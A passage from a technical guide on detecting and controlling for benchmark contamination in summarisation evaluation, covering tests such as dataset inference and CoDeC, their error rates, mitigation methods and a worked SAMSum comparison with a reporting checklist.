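Summarisation benchmarks seldom offer a comparison set that is known to be unseen but otherwise resembles the test set. New BBC articles are certainly unseen, but they differ in date from XSum's. Newsroom's developers could use the 8 per cent of their data that they never released, provided that the model was not trained on the same stories and page descriptions from the web. XSum was split at random, so its training and test splits can also be compared with each other. If the training split is significantly more familiar to the model,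 the model has probably had more exposure to it. If there is no difference, the model may have been trained on both splits or on neither.

The test is weaker if the model was trained on only part of the training split. Flan 2021 kept only about 15 per cent of XSum's, so about 85 per cent of the articles in a random sample of that split would be unseen. The average difference would shrink to about 15 per cent of its size under full exposure, and t for 1,000 articles would drop from 4.0 to 0.6. Using all 11,334 test articles and as many training articles would raise t only to 2.0.

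A variant called post-hoc dataset inference tries to avoid the need for an unseen comparison set by using text that a language model generates to resemble the suspect set. Another variant, described in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), needs only the model's written output, not token probabilities. The paper acknowledges that this method fails if the model trained on less than half of the suspect set, so it would not detect XSum in Flan 2021.

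### CoDeC

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced a test called CoDeC that needs token probabilities but no comparison set. It measures whether showing the model one example from a dataset helps it predict another. An XSum pair tells an untrained model a good deal about what XSum summaries look like. A model that has trained on XSum already knows this, and the extra text may disturb what it has memorised. For each example x,

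Δ(x) = average log probability of x after another example − average log probability of x alone

CoDeC score = share of examples for which Δ(x) is below zero

Suppose a model gives a reference an average log probability of −2.1 alone and −1.8 after another XSum pair. Δ is +0.3, so the reference does not count towards the score. If a model tuned on XSum gives the reference −1.2 alone and −1.3 after the other pair, Δ is −0.1 and the reference counts.

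Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80 per cent as a warning sign of contamination. Most unseen datasets scored below 20 per cent, but some reached 60. In tests on models with published training data, CoDeC separated datasets that a model had trained on from newer ones with an AUC of 99.9 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for Min-K%. These AUCs are for whole datasets, so they are not comparable with AUCs for individual texts.

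CoDeC detects whether a model is familiar with a kind of data, not whether it has seen particular examples. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, the CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions the model had never seen. Training on shortened or altered versions had a similar effect. A model tuned on XSum's training split would probably score high on the test split too, so CoDeC is a reasonable test for exposure to the training split but cannot show whether the test references leaked.

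CoDeC ignores the first ten tokens of each example, which would remove most or all of a Gigaword headline and much of an XSum reference. Scoring each article together with its summary would avoid this, but most of the scored tokens would then come from the article. To test the references, an evaluator should supply the article first, score only the reference tokens and skip fewer than ten of them. A very diverse dataset can also score high even if the model never trained on it, because one example does little to help the model predict the next. This could happen with Newsroom, which draws on 38 publishers. Comparing several models on the same dataset helps to reveal such cases.

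A rewritten copy of a benchmark can serve as a control only if it doesn't change what a model can learn from the examples in its context. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports CoDeC scores on GSM8K from 21.2 per cent for Gemma-2-2B to 78.1 per cent for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. A control version with redefined arithmetic operators scored 0.0 per cent for every model, and its developers took this as confirmation that the original had leaked. But an example that shows how the new operators work would help any model with the next problem, so the control would score close to zero whether or not the original had leaked.

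### Measuring overlap between outputs and references

A common shortcut is to have the model summarise the test documents and count how many n-grams its summaries share with the references. In *NexusSum*, Kim and Kim (2025) used this method to check whether Mistral Large had been trained on four benchmarks of books, films and television episodes, and they tabulated the proportion of n-grams in common.

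| Length of n-gram | BookSum | MovieSum | MENSA | SummScreenFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 2.00% | 1.82% | 1.92% | 0.66% |
| 6 words | 0.46% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.11% |
| 8 words | 0.15% | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.02% |

Kim and Kim conclude that contamination is negligible and that the model has not memorised the references. Assuming the figures are averages over summaries, the table shows only that the model did not recite any reference in full in response to that prompt. MovieSum has 200 test films, so one complete copy of a reference would add 0.5 percentage points to the average, and the 8-word figure is only 0.08 per cent. A different prompt, such as guided completion, might still draw out a memorised reference.

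Low overlap is even weaker evidence that a model has not trained on the benchmark's training split. A model trained only on that split has learned the style of the references but has not seen the test references, so its summaries need not share long word sequences with them. In the Harwick example, Summary B ("Councillors in Harwick are shutting its sole public baths in March") shares no four-word sequence with the reference, yet a model trained on all of XSum's training split could have written it.

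High overlap between a model's output and the reference summary can be just as misleading, because it can arise without any training on the benchmark. On CNN/DailyMail, a baseline that copies the start of each article gets a high ROUGE score despite having no training data. Evaluators using overlap as evidence of training on the benchmark should first discard any sequence that also occurs in the article.

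A model's summaries could reveal quite a lot about its training data on XSum, where references often contain facts that the truncated article lacks. A model that supplies such a fact in the reference's words has probably seen the story, but one that supplies it in different words may have learned it from other coverage.

### How reliable the tests are in practice

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested dataset inference, its post-hoc variant and CoDeC under conditions closer to a real audit, with benchmark-sized samples and models that had gone through several stages of tuning. Where they knew what the models had trained on, the tests gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60 per cent), counting CoDeC's inconclusive results as wrong.

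| Test | Pythia, parts of its pretraining corpus | OLMo 2, benchmarks | Medical models | Polish models | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 | 47 of 66 | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | Not tested | Not tested | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 | 35 of 66 | 71 of 144 (49%) |

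CoDeC's total is low partly because the test required it to tell training splits from test splits. On Pythia it flagged every split of both kinds, so half its results counted as wrong, although it correctly recognised the type of data. Post-hoc dataset inference did well on OLMo 2 mainly because it labelled nearly every split "not trained", and most were unseen.

Dataset inference did best overall, but its errors are the most worrying for an evaluator. On OLMo 2 it flagged the training splits of GSM8K, MMLU and DROP at all three model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues count only the GSM8K results as correct and suggest that the training and test splits of the other two benchmarks differ in difficulty or style. However, the DROP results may also be correct, because OLMo 2's training included Flan data and Flan 2021 includes DROP. Detectors are therefore hard to validate even on a model with open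 data.

The same test missed real exposure in tuning data. It missed the training split of MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, in all seven medical models. It also often missed the supervised tuning data in the Polish models, for which some held-out sets were so small that the researchers had to cut the comparisons to about 1,600 and 1,150 examples. The test also flagged another tuning dataset in models that had not trained on it.

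*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes two causes of such failures. A test is invalid if the comparison set differs from the suspect set for reasons other than training, and underpowered if the comparison is fair but the sample is too small. A larger sample fixes only the second problem. A test on SAMSum would probably be underpowered because the test set has only 819 chats, while a test on CNN/DailyMail would probably be invalid because the dataset is split by date. Zarzecki and colleagues did not cover free-form writing tasks such as summarisation, so these error rates may not carry over exactly.

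### What a positive result is worth

A detector with known, moderate error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if few benchmarks are contaminated. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 benchmarks, 5 of which have test pairs that leaked into its training data. The detector finds 80 per cent of real leaks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean benchmarks, the rate that a p-value threshold of 0.1 allows when the statistical test is valid. On average, it will flag 4 contaminated benchmarks and 9.5 clean ones.

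| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Clean | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

If 5 of 100 benchmarks had leaked, a detector that catches 80 per cent of leaks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean benchmarks would flag 13.5 benchmarks on average. Only 4 of those would have leaked, so a positive result would be right 30 per cent of the time. If 50 of the 100 had leaked, a positive result from the same detector would be right 89 per cent of the time. With 5 leaks and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would be right 81 per cent of the time.

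How far to trust a positive result therefore depends as much on how likely exposure already was as on the detector. Models tuned on public mixtures have often seen XSum's training split, so a positive CoDeC result for such a model is believable. They have probably seen test pairs in those mixtures much less often, so one positive result is weak evidence that they did. A second detector adds little if both would make the same mistake, for example because the comparison articles are newer than the benchmark articles.

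Published contamination verdicts often do not specify the kind of exposure. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) lists XL-Sum as contaminated for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B, but readers cannot tell from the single mark given to each model whether the model had seen the test summaries or only the training split.

None of these tests can reliably separate training-split exposure from test-pair exposure. The clearest evidence of test-pair exposure is a long, exact completion of a test reference that the model could not have derived from the article, but a negative result on any of the tests does not rule out such exposure.

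| Test | Access needed | What a positive result means | Can it separate the two kinds of exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided completion | Text only | The model has probably memorised the completed text | Yes, if it completes test references exactly; a negative result settles nothing |
| Membership inference with a shadow model | Text, plus similar unseen pairs | The pair resembles those used in recent fine-tuning | In principle, but only weakly on CNN/DailyMail |
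| Zlib or Min-K% | Token probabilities | The text is unusually familiar | Not for single examples |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities, plus an unseen set from the same distribution | The suspect set is more familiar than the comparison set | In principle; unreliable on real benchmark splits |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | The model knows this kind of data | No |
| Output overlap | Text only | The summaries share wording with the references | Only if long matches are absent from the article |

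## Running and reporting an evaluation that controls for overlap

No test can reliably show that a closed model never trained on a benchmark, so evaluators also need ways to reduce the effect of any such training on scores. The best method depends on whether they can retrain the model, whether they can pay for new test material and what the score is meant to measure.

### Retraining without the benchmark

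A developer can remove a benchmark from the mixture, tune the model again and compare the scores. For SAMSum, the most informative design uses three versions of the model: one tuned on the full mixture, one without SAMSum and one without any summarisation dataset. The gap between the first two estimates the gain from SAMSum's training split, and the gap between the last two estimates the gain from other summarisation data. The developer should replace the removed examples with examples of other tasks to keep the amount of training equal. This design requires two extra tuning runs and doesn't remove overlap in the pretraining data.

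Developers often remove benchmarks by task name. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, describe a model whose tuning data included up to 100,000 examples from OpenOrca, the collection that pairs Flan instructions with GPT-written answers. They filtered out examples with any of ten task names:

| Benchmark | Names on the list |
|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | `ai2_arcARCChallenge:1.0.0`, `ai2_arcARCEasy:1.0.0`, `task228_arc_answer_generation_easy`, `task229_arc_answer_generation_hard` |
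| HellaSwag | `hellaswag:1.1.0`, `task1389_hellaswag_completion` |
| GSM8K | `cot_gsm8k`, `cot_gsm8k_ii` |
| DROP | `drop:2.0.0` |
| Winogrande (pronoun resolution) | `winogrande:1.1.0` |

None of these is a summarisation task, because the researchers did not test summarisation. SOLAR may therefore have trained on SAMSum chats from OpenOrca, and the filter does not rule out overlap if someone later tests it on SAMSum.

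The list also shows how easily a name filter can miss a dataset. It has four entries for ARC, in two naming styles, because Flan 2022 incorporated several older collections. A filter for "samsum" could miss a copy of the dataset under a numbered task name, and it would find nothing in a derived dataset whose developers had removed the task names.

A name filter also leaves in training data for similar tasks. Kim and colleagues wrote extra mathematics examples based on the MATH dataset to avoid contaminating GSM8K. Adding them to a general instruction set raised GSM8K accuracy from 52.2 to 64.8 per cent. This is a legitimate way to improve a model, but the higher score no longer shows what the model can do without training on similar tasks. The same applies if a developer removes SAMSum but keeps DialogSum, the other collection of chats, because the model is still trained to summarise chats.

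Searching for matching text can find test items whatever dataset name they appear under, but it normally leaves the training split in place, so a developer should use both methods. For a claim about a held-out task, someone also has to read the task list and remove related tasks. Chanda and colleagues note that Flan's developers removed 44 tasks related to MMLU before treating it as held out. For summarisation, related tasks would include writing headlines and email subject lines. Requests for summaries in general chat data would still be hard to find.

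### New documents and new references

Most evaluators cannot retrain the model, but they can test it on documents published after its training ended. Goyal and colleagues did this with news articles in 2022, and several groups have since built similar test sets.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 articles from the *Guardian*'s science section and had four open models summarise them. They used no reference summaries, and had language models compare the summaries in pairs.

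*BriefMe* (2025) is a benchmark of legal briefs that includes a task of summarising an argument as a heading. Its developers added 168 briefs published after every tested model's training cut-off. Scores from a language-model judge averaged only 0.7 per cent lower on these than on the older briefs, which suggests that memorisation had helped little. However, the judge rated the best model's headings 0.8 points above the lawyers' own, so its scores did not measure similarity to the originals. ROUGE scores, which do measure this, might have fallen further.

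Liu and colleagues kept their five existing datasets but added a comparison with newly written human summaries. The human lead over language models in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. The new writers may have written better summaries than the original ones did, so the larger lead does not measure contamination.

| Test set | Documents | References | Overlap that could remain |
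|---|---|---|---|
| Zarei and colleagues | 200 science articles, July to October 2025 | None | Practice at summarising news |
| *BriefMe*, later briefs | 168 legal briefs, February 2025 or later | The lawyers' own headings | Practice on older briefs and headings |
| Liu and colleagues, new summaries | Documents from five existing datasets | Freshly written summaries | The documents and their original references |

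An easier option is to screen an existing test set. For their multilingual study, Wang and colleagues ran Golchin and Surdeanu's completion test on each candidate item with GPT-4o and five open models. They drew most of the test set from items that passed, but kept a few that failed because some language pairs had only a few hundred items. Completion tests miss much of what a model has memorised, so screening gives weaker protection than using only texts published after the models' training cutoff.

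Selecting test items by publication date protects only against exposure to test pairs. A model that has learned the benchmark's style still has an advantage. Newly written references can remove most of that advantage if the writers follow a brief that calls for a different style and every model gets the same brief in its prompt.

The evaluator also needs to know the data cut-off for the last stage of training, not just for pretraining, and should turn off web access during the test. Even then, the protection is temporary. The *Guardian* articles were over a year old when Zarei and colleagues' paper appeared in November 2026, so they could have been in the training data of a model trained that autumn.

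A lower score on new documents may only mean that they are harder. Testing a second model with no known exposure on both the original and new documents can show how much harder the new ones are, as it can for matched and unmatched items.

### Giving every model the same training

An evaluator can tune every model on the same task data before testing, which gives them all the advantage that one model might otherwise have. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend this method and applied it to 56 pretrained models on MMLU and GSM8K. Before this tuning, models trained after November 2023 led older ones with equal pretraining compute by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After all the models had trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU or 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, the gap was 0.5 points on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant.

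They also deliberately gave one copy of each older model an unfair advantage by tuning it on the task data. The tuned copies scored 9 points higher than the untuned ones on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. After they tuned both groups further, each lead fell to 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the method can cancel an advantage gained from training on task data, at least on tests with short, definite answers.

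Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the test to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They tuned each model on each benchmark's own training split, tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on validation data. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. The average tau rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it.

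None of the 24 benchmarks is for summarisation. To apply the method to SAMSum, an evaluator would tune every model on the 14,732 training pairs, choose settings on the validation split and compare ROUGE scores on the test split. The choice of tuning data probably matters more for summarisation than for multiple-choice questions, because each dataset has its own style of reference summary. For example, tuning every model on CNN/DailyMail would not teach the other models what Flan-T5 learned from SAMSum.

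*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that, even on reasoning tasks, the same base model can score very differently after tuning on different datasets. It proposes using reinforcement learning at test time instead, which needs no training set. Applying this to summarisation would require a way to reward good summaries without references, which is itself difficult.

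Equal training shows which model will be best after tuning on similar data. This is useful to a company that plans to tune whichever model it buys, but not to one that will use the model as it is, because the procedure deliberately removes differences in how ready the models were before tuning. Equal training also does not remove memorised test references, and it requires access that many commercial providers do not offer. The computation required grows quickly too. Zhang and colleagues tuned 1,464 models, all based on models with at most 14 billion parameters.

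The method could also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a leaderboard as a game between developers who can train specifically for the test. Under current rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers do, at least one could gain by changing only its own strategy. If the organisers tune every model before testing, under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks the models by their underlying quality.

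### Ratings and scores that need no reference

Human raters do not need a reference summary, so a model gains nothing directly from having memorised one. A good starting point is to rate each aspect of quality separately, as Liu and colleagues did. Three people rated each set of summaries in random order, without knowing who or what had written them.

Language-model judges are cheaper, but Zarei and colleagues found two strong biases in the four they tested, one of them towards longer summaries. Where a judge had a consistent preference, it chose the longer summary 74 per cent of the time, although the winners averaged only 13 to 14 words longer. They then had each model revise its summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The average gap fell to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57 per cent.

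This bias could mislead an evaluator who uses a judge to check a ROUGE result. Training on SAMSum or XSum teaches a model to write short summaries, which raises its ROUGE score but may lower the judge's rating. If the two results then differ, the cause may be length rather than quality. The evaluator should set the same length limit for every model and check that the summaries keep to it. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the share of first drafts within 10 per cent of the target length ranged from 7 to 60 per cent across models.

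The order of the summaries mattered too. When judges had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. Allowing ties and prompting the judge to reflect before deciding reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. These figures measure how consistent the judges were, not how well they agreed with people.

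A scoring model may also have learned from the benchmark it is supposed to replace. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) describes three collections of human ratings that researchers use to check automatic scores. SummEval covers 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with summaries from 23 models, and the two QAGS collections contain 239 summaries from XSum and 235 from CNN/DailyMail. A scorer developed on such ratings may work well on CNN/DailyMail and XSum but poorly on chats. A judge whose own instruction tuning included XSum may give higher scores to summaries written in the BBC's style. Liu and colleagues excluded each judge's ratings of its own summaries, but this does not help if the judge and another model were trained on the same data.

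One way to check is to give the scorer pairs of summaries with the same content in different styles. For the Harwick story, one could be "Harwick council will close its only swimming pool in March" and the other "The only swimming pool in Harwick is due to close in March, the council has decided." If the scorer consistently rates the first style higher across a few hundred such pairs, it is rewarding resemblance to the benchmark.

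### Correcting a contaminated score

If no new test material is available, an evaluator may want to estimate what a contaminated model would have scored without the leak. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LNE-Blocking*, propose doing this by disrupting recall while the model writes. The method first has the model answer normally and measures its average entropy, or uncertainty, per token. Low entropy suggests memorised text. The number of tokens to disrupt is

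blocked tokens = (1 − average entropy ÷ 2) × threshold, rounded to a whole number

The model then answers again. At each position up to that number, the method blocks the most likely token, so the model has to use the second most likely one. After that, the model continues normally. The threshold depends on the task. For summarisation it was 30, so the method blocks 24 tokens when the average entropy is 0.4.

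Hou and colleagues tested this on ACLSum, a 2024 dataset of summaries of particular aspects of scientific papers. They simulated contamination by training two Qwen2.5 models on test data for increasing lengths of time. The table gives ROUGE-L scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Method | Clean | Mild leak | Moderate leak | Heavy leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Normal | 14.5 | 22.0 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
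| Qwen2.5-7B | With blocking | 13.5 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Normal | 13.9 | 22.6 | 26.5 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | With blocking | 12.2 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 14.3 |

Blocking brought the heavily contaminated models to within a point of their clean scores. With a mild leak, which is probably closer to most real cases, it removed only about 60 per cent of the inflation and left the scores 3.0 and 3.6 points too high. The paper lists smaller errors for the 7B model (1.3 points for the mild leak and 1.1 for the moderate one), but these do not match the scores it reports.

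Blocking also lowered the clean models' scores by 1.0 and 1.7 points, so an evaluator cannot use it to settle a 2-point difference between models. Forcing a model to change its wording will usually lower ROUGE even if it has memorised nothing, and 30 tokens is about the length of a whole XSum reference. On HumanEval, blocking cut the score of the released version of Phi-1, a small programming model, from 52.4 to 27.4 per cent. Hou and colleagues suspect that Phi-1 had overfitted to its training data, but blocking may also have damaged answers that the model had not memorised.

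Hou and colleagues added each leak after pretraining and updated only a small set of extra parameters, so a leak early in pretraining might behave differently. The evaluator also needs control over how the model picks each token, which providers of hosted models rarely allow.

In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) object to judging corrections for contamination by average scores, because a corrected model can match a clean model's average while getting different questions right. They instead compare the two models' answer probabilities on each item. Their correction trains several copies of the contaminated model with the data in different orders and treats disagreement between confident copies as a sign of memorisation. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions. Until a correction passes an item-by-item test on summaries, evaluators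 should present corrected ROUGE scores as rough estimates.

### A worked evaluation on SAMSum

Suppose a company wants software to summarise its employees' messenger chats. It is choosing between Flan-T5-XL and Model B, a chat model it can use only over the internet. On SAMSum's test split, Flan-T5-XL leads by 15 ROUGE-L points. The company wants to know whether Flan-T5-XL would also do better on new chats. Model B and all the results in this example are invented.

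Flan-T5-XL's tuning mixture included SAMSum's training split. The procedure for building Flan 2021 excluded test splits, and the tables in the 2024 CONDA report do not list SAMSum under C4, the model's pretraining corpus. Flan-T5-XL's exposure to test pairs is therefore unlikely but not ruled out. Model B's exposure is unknown.

**Choosing a control.** The company cannot retrain Model B or control how it picks tokens. It will use the chosen model without further tuning, so comparing the models after giving both the same training would not measure how they will perform in use. The company decides to commission new chats and references, and to have people rate some of the summaries.

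Freelance writers produce the chats after both models have been released and keep them off the web. A second group writes the reference summaries, following the company's own brief, which asks for two sentences, with any decision first and any deadline second. Both models get this brief in the prompt. If the writers followed SAMSum's rules instead, Flan-T5-XL would still have an advantage because it was trained on that format. The company sends Model B the chats but never the references.

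**How many chats.** Both models summarise every chat, so the analysis can use the difference between their scores on each one. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of chats is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ δ²

where s is the standard deviation of those differences. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same chat, then

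s² = 2 × 15² × (1 − r)

The figure of 15 is an assumption, slightly above the 14 points estimated earlier for CNN/DailyMail because SAMSum's references are shorter. With δ = 2, the formulas give:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of differences, s | New chats needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17.7 | 618 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 441 |
| 0.7 | 11.6 | 265 |

The company assumes a correlation of 0.5 and plans for 441 chats. If a chat and its reference take 15 minutes to write, that is about 110 hours of work. Giving each model different chats would require 882 per model. Detecting a 1-point difference would require 1,764 chats, even if the models shared them. A pilot with 50 chats would show whether the assumed value of s is reasonable before the company pays for the rest.

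Flan-T5-XL leads by 3.0 points on the new chats. With s = 15, the standard error is 15/√441, or 0.71, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.6 to 4.4. Raters compare the two models' summaries of 100 of the chats and prefer Model B on 52 and Flan-T5-XL on 40, with 8 ties. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

The company's report could read:

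> Flan-T5-XL's training data included SAMSum's training split; Model B's training data are unpublished. Flan-T5-XL scored 15 ROUGE-L points higher than Model B on SAMSum's 819 test chats, but only 3.0 points higher (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.4) on 441 new chats with references in our own format. Raters had no clear preference between the models' summaries of 100 of the new chats. These results do not show how well either model would summarise without earlier training on the task.

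This wording avoids the terms "contaminated" and "zero-shot" for the SAMSum score because readers use both in different ways. It also avoids putting the effect of training on SAMSum at 12 points. The lead shrank by that much, far more than chance would explain, but the new chats differ from SAMSum's in content as well as in the format of their references.

To separate these causes, the company could commission a second set of references for the same new chats, written to SAMSum's rules. If Flan-T5-XL's lead returned to about 15 points, the format of the references would explain most of the change. If it stayed near 3, the chats would be the more likely cause.

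### Reporting checklist

- **Claim:** what the score is meant to show, and for which documents and readers.
- **Models:** the exact version of each, the cut-off date of its last training stage, and whether it had web access.
- **Exposure:** for each model, whether it trained on the benchmark's training split and on its test pairs. Answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and give the evidence.
- **Test set:** the version, split and number of items, who wrote the references and when, and under what instructions.
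- **Prompts:** the full wording, any worked examples, and the length limit.
- **Control:** the method used to reduce the effect of overlap, and the kinds of overlap it leaves.
- **Scores:** results for every model and for a baseline that copies from the document, with confidence intervals and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.
- **Raters and scoring models:** how many people rated each summary and what they saw. For an automatic judge, the version, any known training on the benchmark, and the results with the summaries in both orders.
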